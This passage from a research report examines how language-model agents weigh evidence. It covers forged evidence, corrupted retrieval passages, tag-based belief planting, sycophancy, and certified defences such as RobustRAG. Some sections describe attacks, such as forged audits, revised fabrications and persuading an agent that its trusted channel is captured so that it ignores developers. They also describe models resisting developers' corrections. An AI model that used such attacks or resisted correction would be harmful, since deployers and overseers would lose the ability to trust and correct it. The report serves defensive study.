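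Filtering also needs a lot of data, on the order of d/ε² points, or about 100 million in the example. A large training set may have that many, but an agent that has read a dozen documents has far too few to tell a coordinated shift from chance.

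## How much does one input move a language model, and how can that be measured?

A statistician can work out an estimator's influence function from its formula. Nobody has such a formula for a language model's beliefs, so researchers measure the influence directly by asking the model a question, adding a piece of evidence, asking again and comparing the answers. A good reasoner also responds to evidence, so a large change is not necessarily a fault. To interpret the result, researchers need a benchmark for how much the answer should have changed.

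### One suggested answer

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* offers a benchmark for a simple case, in which a tool or a user suggests an answer to a problem. One example is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, with a calculator that reports 137. Let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to an answer y before it sees the suggestion, and p(y) the probability afterwards. For a suggested answer v and any other answer y, the paper proposes the law

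log [p(v)/p(y)] = w × log [q(v)/q(y)] + φ

The prior weight w is the share of the model's earlier log-odds that it keeps. The tilt φ is the push the suggestion gives to v.

A Bayesian has a prior weight of exactly 1, and a tilt that depends only on the source:

φ = log [r/(1 − r)] − log ν(v | y)

Here r is the probability that the source is right, and ν(v | y) is the probability that it reports v, given that it errs and the truth is y. If the calculator is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 100 wrong answers, the tilt is 2.2 + 4.6 = 6.8 nats. If half of its errors on this problem are 137, the tilt is 2.9 nats.

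Suppose a model initially favours 127 over 137 by 4 nats, or odds of 55:1. After a tilt of 6.8 nats towards 137, a Bayesian would favour 137 by about 16:1. A model with a prior weight of 0.4 keeps only 1.6 nats of 127's initial lead, so it favours 137 by about 180:1.

The experiments covered twelve open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, eight subjects from arithmetic and logic to genetics and quantum mechanics, and more than ten million trials. A model separately solved each problem unaided, judged a suggested answer, and solved the problem with the suggestion in view. The researchers measured q before showing any suggestion. They then showed different suggested values for the same problem and estimated w from how strongly the final log-odds depended on the initial log-odds.

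Across the nine models given the main arithmetic test, the prior weight ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. The prior weight was lower for tool outputs (0.00 to 0.44) than for user statements (0.30 to 0.85). The tilt towards the suggested answer ranged from 7 to 36 nats across models. A tilt of 7 nats can be reasonable for a source that is right about half the time and spreads its errors evenly over a thousand values. A tilt of 36 nats would be reasonable only for a source that is wrong less than once in a billion answers.

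The Bayesian benchmark assumes that the model's initial probabilities are sound. When they aren't, a prior weight below 1 can improve the result. On most of the problems where a model had a characteristic wrong answer, it initially gave that answer more probability than the correct one, typically by 2.9 to 9.6 nats.

A forger could also exploit these characteristic errors, finding them by running the same model many times. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time when someone suggested it, compared with 6% for similar wrong answers. Models also accepted a wrong value more often when a user wrote "my calculator showed" it than when the user only said they believed it, by a median of 18 percentage points, although anyone can type either phrase.

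Whether a suggestion helps or harms a model can depend on how often the model solves the problem alone. On problems that models almost never solved alone, a wrong answer close to the truth raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems that they always solved alone, it cut their accuracy to 41%. A test of influence therefore needs to record the model's accuracy without the suggestion.

### Answers that a model has already rejected

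The largest gap between judgement and use appeared in logic puzzles, which ask for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one. When the models could work through the check step by step, eleven of the twelve rejected 90% to 100% of the invalid solutions, and the twelfth rejected 73%. But when they were shown these solutions and had to solve the same puzzles, they adopted 93% to 100% of the ones they had rejected, and for Qwen3-32B both rates were 100%.

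A model could also reject every bad solution by calling everything invalid. This explanation is unlikely for most of the models, because eleven scored between 67% and 100% on a separate test of single conditions, where guessing scores 50%.

In the physics and molecular biology cases with enough data to tell, models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected. Most of them reasoned very little before answering, and ten of the twelve wrote a median of 33 tokens or fewer out of an allowed 4,096. Gemma-4-31B, the exception, adopted 45% of wrong answers when it reasoned least and 21% when it reasoned most. The results may therefore not carry over to leading models that reason at length by default.

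A cap on likelihood ratios would not fix this problem, because the model already rates the suggestion as wrong but its answer does not follow that rating.

### Fabricated evidence and how to read the percentages

Forged evidence often comes with an argument, unlike a suggested number. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 4,800 false claims from real news articles and used GPT-4.1 to write supporting evidence for each. In three separate roles, GPT-4.1 drafted the evidence, looked for conflicts with known facts, and rewrote the text to remove them. Seven models, counting Qwen-turbo with and without reasoning as two, then rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

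The evidence raised belief scores by an average of 93% compared with the same claims without evidence. This percentage is easy to misread because it depends on where the scale starts, which here is 1. GPT-5's score for the most subtle false claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91, an increase of 102%. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same answers would be 0.94 and 2.91, an increase of 210%. The raw scores are clearer. Averaged over all models and difficulty levels, they rose from about 1.8 to 3.4, or from disbelief to slightly above the midpoint.

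A single refined item raised GPT-5's score by 85.4%. If GPT-5 started at its average from the main test, about 1.6, the item brought it to about 3.0, the midpoint of the scale. The evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations and 38% of Qwen2.5-72B's on 800 questions such as whether to get vaccinated. Reasoning did not protect Qwen-turbo, whose scores were 23% higher with reasoning than without it.

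These results show that polished forgeries can persuade models, but not how much of the change was unreasonable. Human experts judged 89.5% of the forged evidence credible, so a careful reader with no other sources would also have changed their beliefs. The ratings are not probabilities, so they can't be compared with a Bayesian likelihood ratio. The main test also did not include true claims with genuine evidence.

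*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison for honest evidence. Its benchmark contains 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a drug makes a gene less active in a certain type of cancer cell. Models read up to 16 results from related experiments and state the probability of the hypothesis after each one. The change in log-odds is Good's weight of evidence, and the outcome of the actual experiment shows whether the change was the right size.

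If a model's updates are the right size, evidence that moves its log odds by one nat changes the real log odds by one nat on average. For every model tested, the real change was smaller. It was 0.13 nats for Qwen3-30B without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large, and 0.89 nats for a version trained to give accurate probabilities. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol fell in between. Multiplying every update by the model's figure, which is a form of tempering, would correct the average size, but an extreme forgery could still move the model by any amount.

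### How firmly a model holds a belief

Two agents can give the same answer but respond very differently to the next piece of evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty both give heads a 50% probability, but the next toss should change the first person's prediction much more. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the current prediction the content of a belief, and uses "weight" for the number of new observations the belief is worth.

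One way to measure how much weight a language model gives its existing belief is to tell it about past coin tosses, add m new ones and ask for a new estimate. Varying both sets of tosses shows how strongly the estimate depends on the old share of heads (slope A) and on the new share (slope S). The belief is then worth m × A/S observations. For a Bayesian with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, A is four times S, so the belief is worth 16 × 4 = 64 observations.

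In nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 coin tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 observations when the prompt listed them one by one, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The weight was no closer to 64 in larger models. Suppose the old tosses were 75% heads and a forger adds 16 tosses with 25% heads. The estimated chance of heads should fall to 65%, ignoring the small effect of a uniform prior. It would fall to 43% if the old tosses had the weight of 9 observations, and to 70% if they had the weight of 151. An agent that replaces its records with a summary to save memory can therefore become either easier or harder to mislead.

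Reasoning largely removed the difference between a summary and the full record. When three of the models wrote down the old totals and added the new tosses before answering, they gave 64 observations a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Li and colleagues also tested three commercial models from the second half of 2026. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full record. Coin tosses are a simple task with an exact answer, so handling them well does not imply good judgement of documents.

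Researchers can also change a belief by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. In two models with 8 billion parameters, this produced the same prediction as a record of tosses, but sixteen new observations mostly undid the effect. In Qwen3.8-27B, the effect persisted. Testing only the current answer would miss this difference.

### Order and accumulated context

Under the law for suggested answers, each new message reduces the weight of everything before it. With a prior weight of 0.5, half of the model's initial log-odds remain after one message and about 6% after four. Tests with two messages support the idea that the second acts on the belief left by the first. A second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had, and an exact repeat added little. Later messages counted for more. Reversing the order of the two messages changed the result by 0.08 to 0.44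 nats for each nat of difference in their strength.

But models do not always give more weight to the last message. In the biology benchmark, Igoe and colleagues found that models gave slightly more weight to early results, by about 0.23 nats in one trained model. Reasoning reduced this bias by about half that amount. An evaluation should therefore present the same evidence in several orders and report the spread.

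Long conversations and documents can also shift a model's positions on questions without a single right answer. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded models' positions before and after debates, persuasion, reading and web research. They also gave the models tasks in which a model's choice of tool revealed its position. The table shows how often each measure changed, a different kind of percentage from the rise in belief scores.

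| Model and activity | Stated position changed | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ten rounds of debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ten rounds of debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading political texts | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, web research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

The models' stated positions mostly changed in the first few rounds of persuasion, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A short test that asks only for opinions can therefore underestimate how much a long session will affect an agent's actions. The debates covered moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests, so a changed answer is not necessarily a worse one.

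### Adding corrupted documents

Many systems retrieve documents and put them into the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B responds as more of its three retrieved passages become false. The test falsified passages by changing names or numbers, or by inserting "not" or "never".

| Corrupted passages out of three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
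|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost | 0.4% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Answers that repeat the false detail | 0% | 11% | 24% | 15% |
| Answers that decline to commit | 31% | 35% | 46% | 63% |

The first row counts only questions that the model answered correctly with intact passages. A lost answer means that the model either gave a false answer or declined to commit to one. With only 37 distinct questions, the 72% figure has a 95% interval from 52% to 92%.

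In the first version of Fasolino's experiment, a rounding rule always corrupted at least one passage, even in the baseline that was meant to be clean. The corrected version also counts how many passages actually changed. When the program tried to alter numbers in all three passages, it changed all three in only 6% of cases, because most passages contained no suitable number. A test that records only the intended amount of corruption can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

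The prompt also told the model to answer only from the passages. When the passages were irrelevant, it always declined to answer, although it answered 84% of the questions correctly with no passages. The test therefore measures the effect of this instruction as well as the model's own judgement.

Models differ greatly when the prompt lets them use their own knowledge. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) gave five models 700 multiple-choice questions with various kinds of corrupted documents.

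| Model | No documents | Accurate documents | Documents with false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 99.7% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 99.4% | 52% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 100% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 98.6% | 27% |

All five models scored close to 100% when given accurate documents, so a test using only accurate documents could not have distinguished them. Claude Opus 4.6 improved almost as much as it could with accurate documents, and its score fell only a little with false ones. The questions come from a well-known benchmark that the models had probably seen in training. That exposure makes false answers easier to recognise, but it does not help an agent searching for something it does not know.

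Four of the five models did worst with moderate contradictions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41% with these, but 56% with either subtle or obvious ones. Similarly, moderate outliers move a redescending estimator more than extreme ones do. But a language model wrote the documents for each level of severity, and no human checked the levels, so the pattern may partly reflect how the documents were written.

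### Predicting a long exposure from a short one

Testing every model with long sets of documents is expensive. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) introduced a shorter test. A model reads five documents in favour of office work and, in a separate run, five mirrored documents in favour of remote work, matched for strength and tone. After each set, it makes six decisions, such as where to hire. Each decision scores 0 for the office option, 1 for a hybrid and 2 for the remote option. The difference in scores between the two runs measures how much the choice of documents affects the model's decisions.

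Usman used this difference directly to predict the effect of 45 other documents, 35 that took one side and ten that were neutral. Across 18 combinations of model and decision, from three models held back for the final test, the average error was 0.17 points. Predicting no effect would have given an average error of 0.44 points. With a threshold of 0.2 points, the short audit flagged nine combinations, all correctly, but missed four others that the longer set affected, so a positive result is more informative than a negative one.

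For three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent, based on GPT-5.6, the short audit correctly ranked which decisions were most sensitive, but the 45 documents surprisingly had less effect than the five. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the average difference was about 0.33 points after five documents and 0.08 after 45. None of the longer set's effects was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The agents may have given the documents less weight because there was so much one-sided material, but Usman's design cannot separate this from other effects of the models or the software around them.

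A tester can use mirrored evidence without knowing the right decision. But with no right decision to compare against, the test cannot show whether a model responded too much. Usman's documents were all synthetic and about remote work, so a different subject needs its own audit.

### An influence curve and a breakdown count

The fuller test below uses ideas from robust statistics to combine these measurements. It is original to this report, not a published benchmark. The setting is the earlier example of the agent that must decide whether to install a software library, after ten honest warnings have lowered the agent's log-odds that the library is safe to −6.9 nats.

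1. **Influence curve.** Add one audit that says the library is safe, vary the likelihood ratio that the audit claims, and plot the shift in the agent's log-odds.
2. **Breakdown count.** Add forged audits until the agent installs an unsafe library, and record the smallest number that works.
3. **Efficiency.** Repeat the test with genuine audits of safe libraries, and record how many the agent needs.

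The table applies the test to three simple rules instead of a language model. The first takes every audit at face value. The second assumes a separate 1% chance that each audit is forged, as in the earlier example. The third ignores any audit with a claimed ratio above 50. The agent installs the library once it is 90% sure the library is safe, which requires a total shift of 9.1 nats.

| Claimed likelihood ratio of each audit | 2 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
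|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift from one audit, face value (nats) | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Shift, 1% forgery allowed | 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Shift, claims above 50 ignored | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audits needed, face value | 14 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Audits needed, 1% forgery allowed | 14 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Audits needed, claims above 50 ignored | 14 | 4 | never | never | never |

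The first three rows of results are influence curves. One rises without limit, one levels off and one falls back to zero. Each of the last three rows gives both the breakdown count and the efficiency, because these rules respond only to what an audit claims, so it takes as many genuine audits as forged ones to move them. An agent can resist forgeries and still accept good evidence quickly only if it uses clues that distinguish the two, such as a valid signature or a finding it can reproduce. Some runs of the test should include such clues, or it will reward agents for resisting genuine and forged evidence alike.

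Parts of this test already exist. Igoe and colleagues measure how much each item shifts the model's log-odds and compare the shift with real outcomes, but they do not increase the claimed strength step by step. Fasolino's experiment is a small breakdown count. Yang and colleagues compare accurate with false documents, which covers both robustness and efficiency. Usman's short audits could help identify which decisions warrant the full test.

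Testing a language model takes more controls than testing a simple rule. If the model gives its prior log-odds a weight of 0.5, even an audit with a likelihood ratio of 1, which is no evidence, moves its log-odds from −6.9 to about −3.5. The tester should therefore repeat the influence curve from several starting beliefs, to separate the strength of the audit from the model's tendency to discount its prior belief. Rounding can also create a false cap, because a model that never states a probability above 99% cannot go above 4.6 nats, and its curve will level off however strongly it responds.

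The test should record both the probability the agent states and whether it installs the library. The two may not match, as happened in the debates and logic puzzles, and a low stated probability offers no protection if the agent installs the library anyway.

Testing with a fixed set of forgeries also reveals little about an attacker who adapts. The third rule appears immune to audits that claim a ratio of 100 or more, but an attacker who discovers its limit can succeed with three audits that each claim a ratio of 50. Similarly, first drafts of fabricated news evidence lowered GPT-5's belief in the most subtle false claims from 1.94 to 1.72, so the model would have looked robust in a test that used only those drafts. One round of revision raised the score to 3.57. The breakdown count should therefore come from an attacker who can revise the forgeries after each attempt. Even then, it is only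 an upper limit, because a more skilful attacker may need fewer forgeries.

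## What does resistance to false evidence cost when the evidence is true?

A claim with a prior probability of one in a million starts at log-odds of −13.8 nats. If no observation can add more than 0.95 nats, the cap for 5% contamination in the normal example, the agent needs at least 15 independent observations to reach even odds, however decisive each one is. Without a cap, a single observation with a likelihood ratio of a million would be enough.

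The cap slows updating on weak evidence much less than on strong evidence. In the normal example, an honest observation adds an average of 0.50 nats without the cap and 0.32 with it, so a true claim reaches even odds after about 43 observations instead of 28.

The 0.95-nat limit is also too strict for many other kinds of evidence. At 5% contamination, Huber's formula allows a likelihood ratio of up to 19, or 2.94 nats, for a report that always appears if the claim is true and never appears honestly if it is false. Five such reports are enough to reach even odds. An agent that applies the 0.95-nat limit to everything it reads therefore waits for three times as many such reports as the theory requires.

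When news breaks, even five independent reports can take a while to appear. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered that it had not happened, and Perplexity suggested that claims that it had came from misinformation. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the errors to inconsistent decisions about when to search the web, noting that ChatGPT searched and answered correctly two days later. Suspicion may also have contributed, though a cap on evidence did not. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computation on it. This was the wrong response because a surprising claim needs more checking.

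### False alarms and missed truths

Whether a delay is acceptable depends on the harm from each mistake. If acting on a false claim causes a loss of F and failing to act on a true one causes a loss of M, the agent should act once the odds that the claim is true exceed F/M. The table shows how many reports this takes for the one-in-a-million claim if every report is as strong as the cap allows.

| Relative cost of the two mistakes | Odds needed to act | Reports needed, cap of 0.95 nats | Reports needed, cap of 2.94 nats |
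|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm 100 times worse | 100:1 | 20 | 7 |
| Equal | 1:1 | 15 | 5 |
| Missed truth 100 times worse | 1:100 | 10 | 4 |
| Missed truth 10,000 times worse | 1:10,000 | 5 | 2 |

These delays can be right. If forgers send a convincing report for 5% of false claims, and one claim in a million is true, there are about 50,000 forged reports for every true one, so an agent that believed the first report it received would almost always be wrong.

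That calculation assumes that forgers target this claim as often as the worst case allows. Suppose forgers write 5% of a source's reports but spread them evenly over a thousand possible false stories. Any particular false story then appears with probability 0.00005, so the likelihood ratio of a report can reach 19,000, and two reports are enough for even odds. An agent can therefore accept surprising news after fewer reports when nobody has a reason to invent that story.

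### Training models to resist persuasion

Training language models to resist false claims can also make them harder to correct. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) demonstrated this early and clearly. The researchers had two small models debate trivia questions, prompting them on how to argue or how receptive to be. They generated several alternative replies at each turn, scored each reply by the correct answers in it and in the turns that followed, and then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

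One version learned only from examples of resisting wrong answers, and another only from examples of accepting right ones. A third learned from a balanced mix of both, a method called persuasion-balanced training. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The first column of results comes from a test in which an adversary argues for false claims over several rounds, and the other two come from new trivia debates.

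| Training | False claims adopted | Right answers kept | Correct arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

A model trained only to resist adopted misinformation about 46 percentage points less often, but it also rejected most correct arguments. Balanced training gave nearly as much protection, and the model accepted slightly more correct arguments than before.

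The resist-only result for this model is partly a training failure, because in some runs the model learned to refuse to answer questions. The 8-billion-parameter version shows the trade-off more clearly. After resist-only training, it kept 55% of its right answers, up from 27%, but accepted only 19% of correct arguments, down from 59%. With balanced training, both rates were about 60%.

The probabilities that the smaller balanced model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative were alone enough to predict about 96% of its decisions to switch or stay. So it mostly accepted corrections to which it already assigned a reasonable probability. That works for trivia the model has partly learned, but it helps little when the model assigns a true claim a probability near zero.

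### How to score both demands

*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, May 2026) compared three trained models on whether they kept correct diagnoses under pressure and whether they revised wrong ones when given valid clinical evidence. In the pressure test, the user challenged correct diagnoses over three rounds without offering new evidence. When the user claimed to be the hospital's Chief of Medicine, GPT-4o abandoned 96% of its correct diagnoses.

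The three training methods were DuET-PD (an earlier method for handling persuasion), persuasion-balanced training (PBT), and R-FT, the researchers' own method. R-FT trains a model on examples in which another model keeps a correct diagnosis under pressure.

Xiao and colleagues say only that their combined score covers both requirements, but the figures are consistent with a score pooled over all 800 questions. Llama 3.1 8B initially answered about three quarters of the questions correctly after each kind of training, so in a pooled score, keeping a right answer counts about three times as much as accepting a correction. The last two columns below assume that the score is pooled.

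| Method | Valid corrections accepted | Combined score | Right answers kept (inferred) | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuET-PD | 98% | 36% | 14% | 56% |
| PBT | 78% | 68% | 65% | 72% |
| R-FT | 60% | 90% | 99% | 79% |

With equal weights, R-FT's lead over PBT shrinks from 22 points to about 8. PBT scores highest when accepting corrections makes up about 65% to 72% of the score, and DuET-PD scores highest above that. The R-FT model rejected four in ten valid corrections, which is not apparent from its combined score of 90%. A hospital would need to choose the weights based on how often its staff correct the model with good evidence, how often they merely insist, and how much harm each mistake does.

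The two situations should have been easy to tell apart in this test, because only the corrections came with new evidence. Forged evidence can look just like a valid correction, so the trade-off between resisting false evidence and accepting true evidence is likely to be worse for an agent that faces forgers.

### Why the two demands conflict

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar pattern in more recent models. When a user suggested a different answer from the model's own, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source the prompt described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so by rejecting most of them, Opus 5 also missed good corrections.

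In each of two smaller models, the researchers then set to zero 1,000 weights that supported giving in to users. The models gave in less often, but they also corrected fewer of their own mistakes when a reliable source pointed them out. This suggests that giving in to users and accepting valid corrections partly share a mechanism.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist unsupported pressure on a set of fact-checking questions. The model gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 54 points less often after seeing genuine evidence. Training for both abilities together reduced the problem, but for each of the four models tested, the two abilities still did not improve together on at least one of the four datasets.

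Part of the conflict between resisting false evidence and accepting true evidence may come from making models answer too quickly. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged small models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. With up to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14% and corrected 43%, so its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

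The challenge contained no evidence, so the improvement came from reconsidering the question. However, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges made models abandon right answers without helping them correct wrong ones, so the benefit may depend on the models and the test.

Lee also gives a rule for when a challenge improves accuracy. If c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons, a challenge helps when the model's initial accuracy is below

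c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B on a set of science questions, c was 49.6% and k was 3.6%, which gives a threshold of 93%. The model's initial accuracy was 86%, below the threshold, so challenges helped. The rule gives equal weight to correcting a wrong answer and abandoning a right one. If abandoning a right answer did ten times as much harm as keeping a wrong one, k would be multiplied by ten, the threshold would fall to 58%, and the same challenges would do more harm than good.

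### Correction by developers and users

A uniform cap also limits an agent's developers, who sometimes need to correct a false belief that came from training or from an attack. Suppose the agent holds a planted belief with log-odds of 20 nats. If the cap is 0.95 nats per message, the developers need 22 messages to bring the belief to even odds.

The developers may not be able to correct the planted belief at all if the agent also guards against copies by putting a single cap on everything from the same source. All their messages together then count for 0.95 nats, and the agent keeps the planted belief.

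Models can also resist users who are right. Ma and colleagues gave four models the same reference note, either as a plain note or as the user's own claim. Each model corrected fewer mistakes on average when the note was presented as the user's claim. The correction rate fell from 61% to 54% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 60% to 45% for Gemma 3 4B. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that resistance to persuasion could make models harder to control, and Xiao and colleagues write that real clinical systems must remain open to correction.

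Developers can also correct an agent's behaviour directly. An order to stop using a library works even if the agent still believes the library is safe, as long as the agent obeys. But a false belief can affect thousands of decisions, and developers cannot anticipate all of them.

### Trusted channels and their capture

The usual reply is that the cap should depend on the message's source. The size of the cap follows from the probability that the message would appear if the claim were false. If that probability is one in a million for a signed message from the developers, one such message can raise a claim with a prior probability of one in a million to even odds.

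A signature shows who sent a message, but the sender can still be wrong. If the developers would send a particular notice by mistake one time in a thousand when its claim is false, the notice's likelihood ratio cannot exceed about a thousand, however secure the signature is.

The agent must also distinguish a verified origin from a claimed one. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's report of a lookup tool's answer moved most models nearly as much as the tool's actual output. GPT-4o's response to the supposed Chief of Medicine shows the same weakness. Ordinary software can verify a signature before the model reads the message, but the model must then give verified messages more weight than unverified ones.

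Training can teach a model to trust a particular channel. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to believe statements inside a designated tag. After reinforcement learning, models from three families believed 74% to 100% of the test statements from two public datasets, all of them false, without citing the prompt as their source. Anyone who can write inside such a tag could therefore plant false beliefs as easily as developers can correct them.

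One protection is to divide trust between two channels. Suppose each can add at most 6.9 nats of evidence, which multiplies the odds by about a thousand. An attacker who captures one channel can raise a one-in-a-million claim only to about 0.1%, while the developers can use both to bring it to even odds. This works only if capturing one channel does not make it easier to capture the other, so the same person should not hold both keys. If either channel fails, the developers lose much of their power to correct the agent.

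An attacker who cannot capture a trusted channel can try to persuade the agent that someone else has captured it. If the agent believes this, it will ignore its developers. The agent therefore needs to be as suspicious of claims about its trusted channels as it is of other claims that someone could benefit from forging.

An agent needs less trust in a source when it can check the claim itself. If someone anonymously posts that a library file has changed, the agent can compare the file with a copy it saved earlier. It can rely on the result as long as the attacker does not control the comparison or the saved copy.

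Checking a claim against the agent's other beliefs is less useful for surprising news. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-30B on questions it had always answered correctly. When other agents contradicted the model, its accuracy fell by 18% on questions where it also knew the related facts well, and by 29% where it knew them less well. Related knowledge helped the model keep true beliefs, but the study used only facts that do not change over time. A true report of a sudden change may contradict everything the agent knows about the subject.

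### Limits on belief and limits on action

An agent can also believe the evidence fully but require more evidence before taking an irreversible step. Suppose a notice warns that a library on a company's server has a back door, a hidden way in for attackers. Disconnecting the server for an hour costs 1, while wiping it unnecessarily or leaving a real back door open costs 10,000. Disconnecting is worthwhile if the odds that the back door is real are at least about 1:10,000, but wiping requires about even odds.

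If the claim starts with a probability of one in a million and the agent caps each report at 0.95 nats, it needs five independent reports before it disconnects the server. An agent without this cap can disconnect the server after the first report whose likelihood ratio is at least 100. Waiting is much less risky once the server is disconnected, so the agent can then look for confirmation before wiping it.

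Wiping should require a set number of independent confirmations, such as notices from two separate channels. A confidence threshold would not be enough, because a forger who can raise the agent's confidence without limit can pass any threshold. Software outside the model can enforce the rule by blocking the wipe command until the confirmations arrive, regardless of the model's confidence.

Limiting the agent's actions still leaves several problems. An attacker can send false warnings repeatedly and keep the server offline, so the agent also needs a limit on how often unconfirmed warnings can trigger even a reversible step. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, for example if the agent must warn people about a fire. A belief based on forged evidence can still affect what the agent tells users and how it interprets later evidence.

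The agent can reduce this last problem by recording how much each source has changed its beliefs. If it later discovers that a forgery shifted its beliefs by 13.8 nats, it can subtract those nats directly, without waiting for honest reports to outweigh them. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a related approach, in which the agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message.

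## Can an agent limit the influence of each document it reads?

A language model usually reads all its documents in one prompt, where a single forged passage can change how it interprets the rest. Developers have to use methods outside the model to limit each document's influence, because the model does not calculate a separate likelihood ratio for each one that they could clip. They can make the model answer from each document separately and combine the answers. They can also remove one passage at a time and measure how much the output changes.

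### One vote per document

Suppose an agent has ten documents about which of three software libraries is safest. The model reads each document in a separate prompt and names one library. It names library A seven times, B twice and C once, so the agent chooses A. Each document can change only one of the ten answers, whatever it contains.

An attacker who can alter documents does the most damage by turning votes for A into votes for B. Altering two documents this way leaves A ahead by 5 votes to 4, but altering a third puts B ahead by 5 to 4. Each altered document reduces the winner's lead by at most two votes, so k altered documents cannot change the result if the lead is greater than 2k. This guarantee, which researchers call a certificate, holds for any text the attacker could write, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

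Conversely, if an agent counts 7, 2 and 1, and assumes that an attacker has altered at most two of the documents, it can conclude that the original documents would also have favoured A. The original documents may themselves be wrong, though, so A may not be the safest.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to retrieval-augmented generation in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, with a system called RobustRAG. They mainly studied an attacker who adds passages, each of which pushes the lowest-ranked passage out of the search results. If three added passages vote for B and push out the original votes for B and C, A wins by 7 to 3. If they push out three votes for A instead, B wins by 5 to 4.

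Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should be the same vote. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer again from these keywords alone. Suppose a keyword must appear in at least three answers to be kept, and one passage may be malicious. The attacker can then decide only whether to keep keywords that appear in exactly two honest answers, because those in three or more are kept anyway and those in fewer can't reach three. If there are four such keywords, there are 16 possible sets. The researchers run the model on every set and certify the question if all 16 answers are right.

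The tests focused on one malicious passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, it had a certificate, which is a proof that the answer would stay correct under attack. The other correct answers may also survive an attack, but this has not been proved. Against real attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attackers' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

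RobustRAG can also put several passages in each prompt, which gives the model more information for each answer but weakens the guarantee. If ten passages go in separate prompts and the answers all agree, the result can withstand four altered passages. If the passages are grouped in pairs, it can withstand only two, and if all ten share a single prompt, it can't withstand any.

### Robust averages

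Another version of RobustRAG combines the answers as the model writes them. For each possible next word, it adds up the probabilities the model gives that word when reading each passage separately. A forged passage can change the total for any word by at most 1. Adding log-probabilities would remove this protection, because a passage that made the model give the right word a probability of one in a million would contribute −13.8 nats.

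By July 2026 researchers had a faster method, which needs only one answer from the model. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, combine the documents' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Their method has four steps:

1. Retrieve eight texts and form all 56 possible groups of three.
2. Represent each group by joining the embeddings of its texts.
3. Find the most central group, the one that needs the smallest radius to reach more than half of all the groups.
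4. Average the embeddings in that group, with more weight on texts that resemble the question, and give the result to the model.

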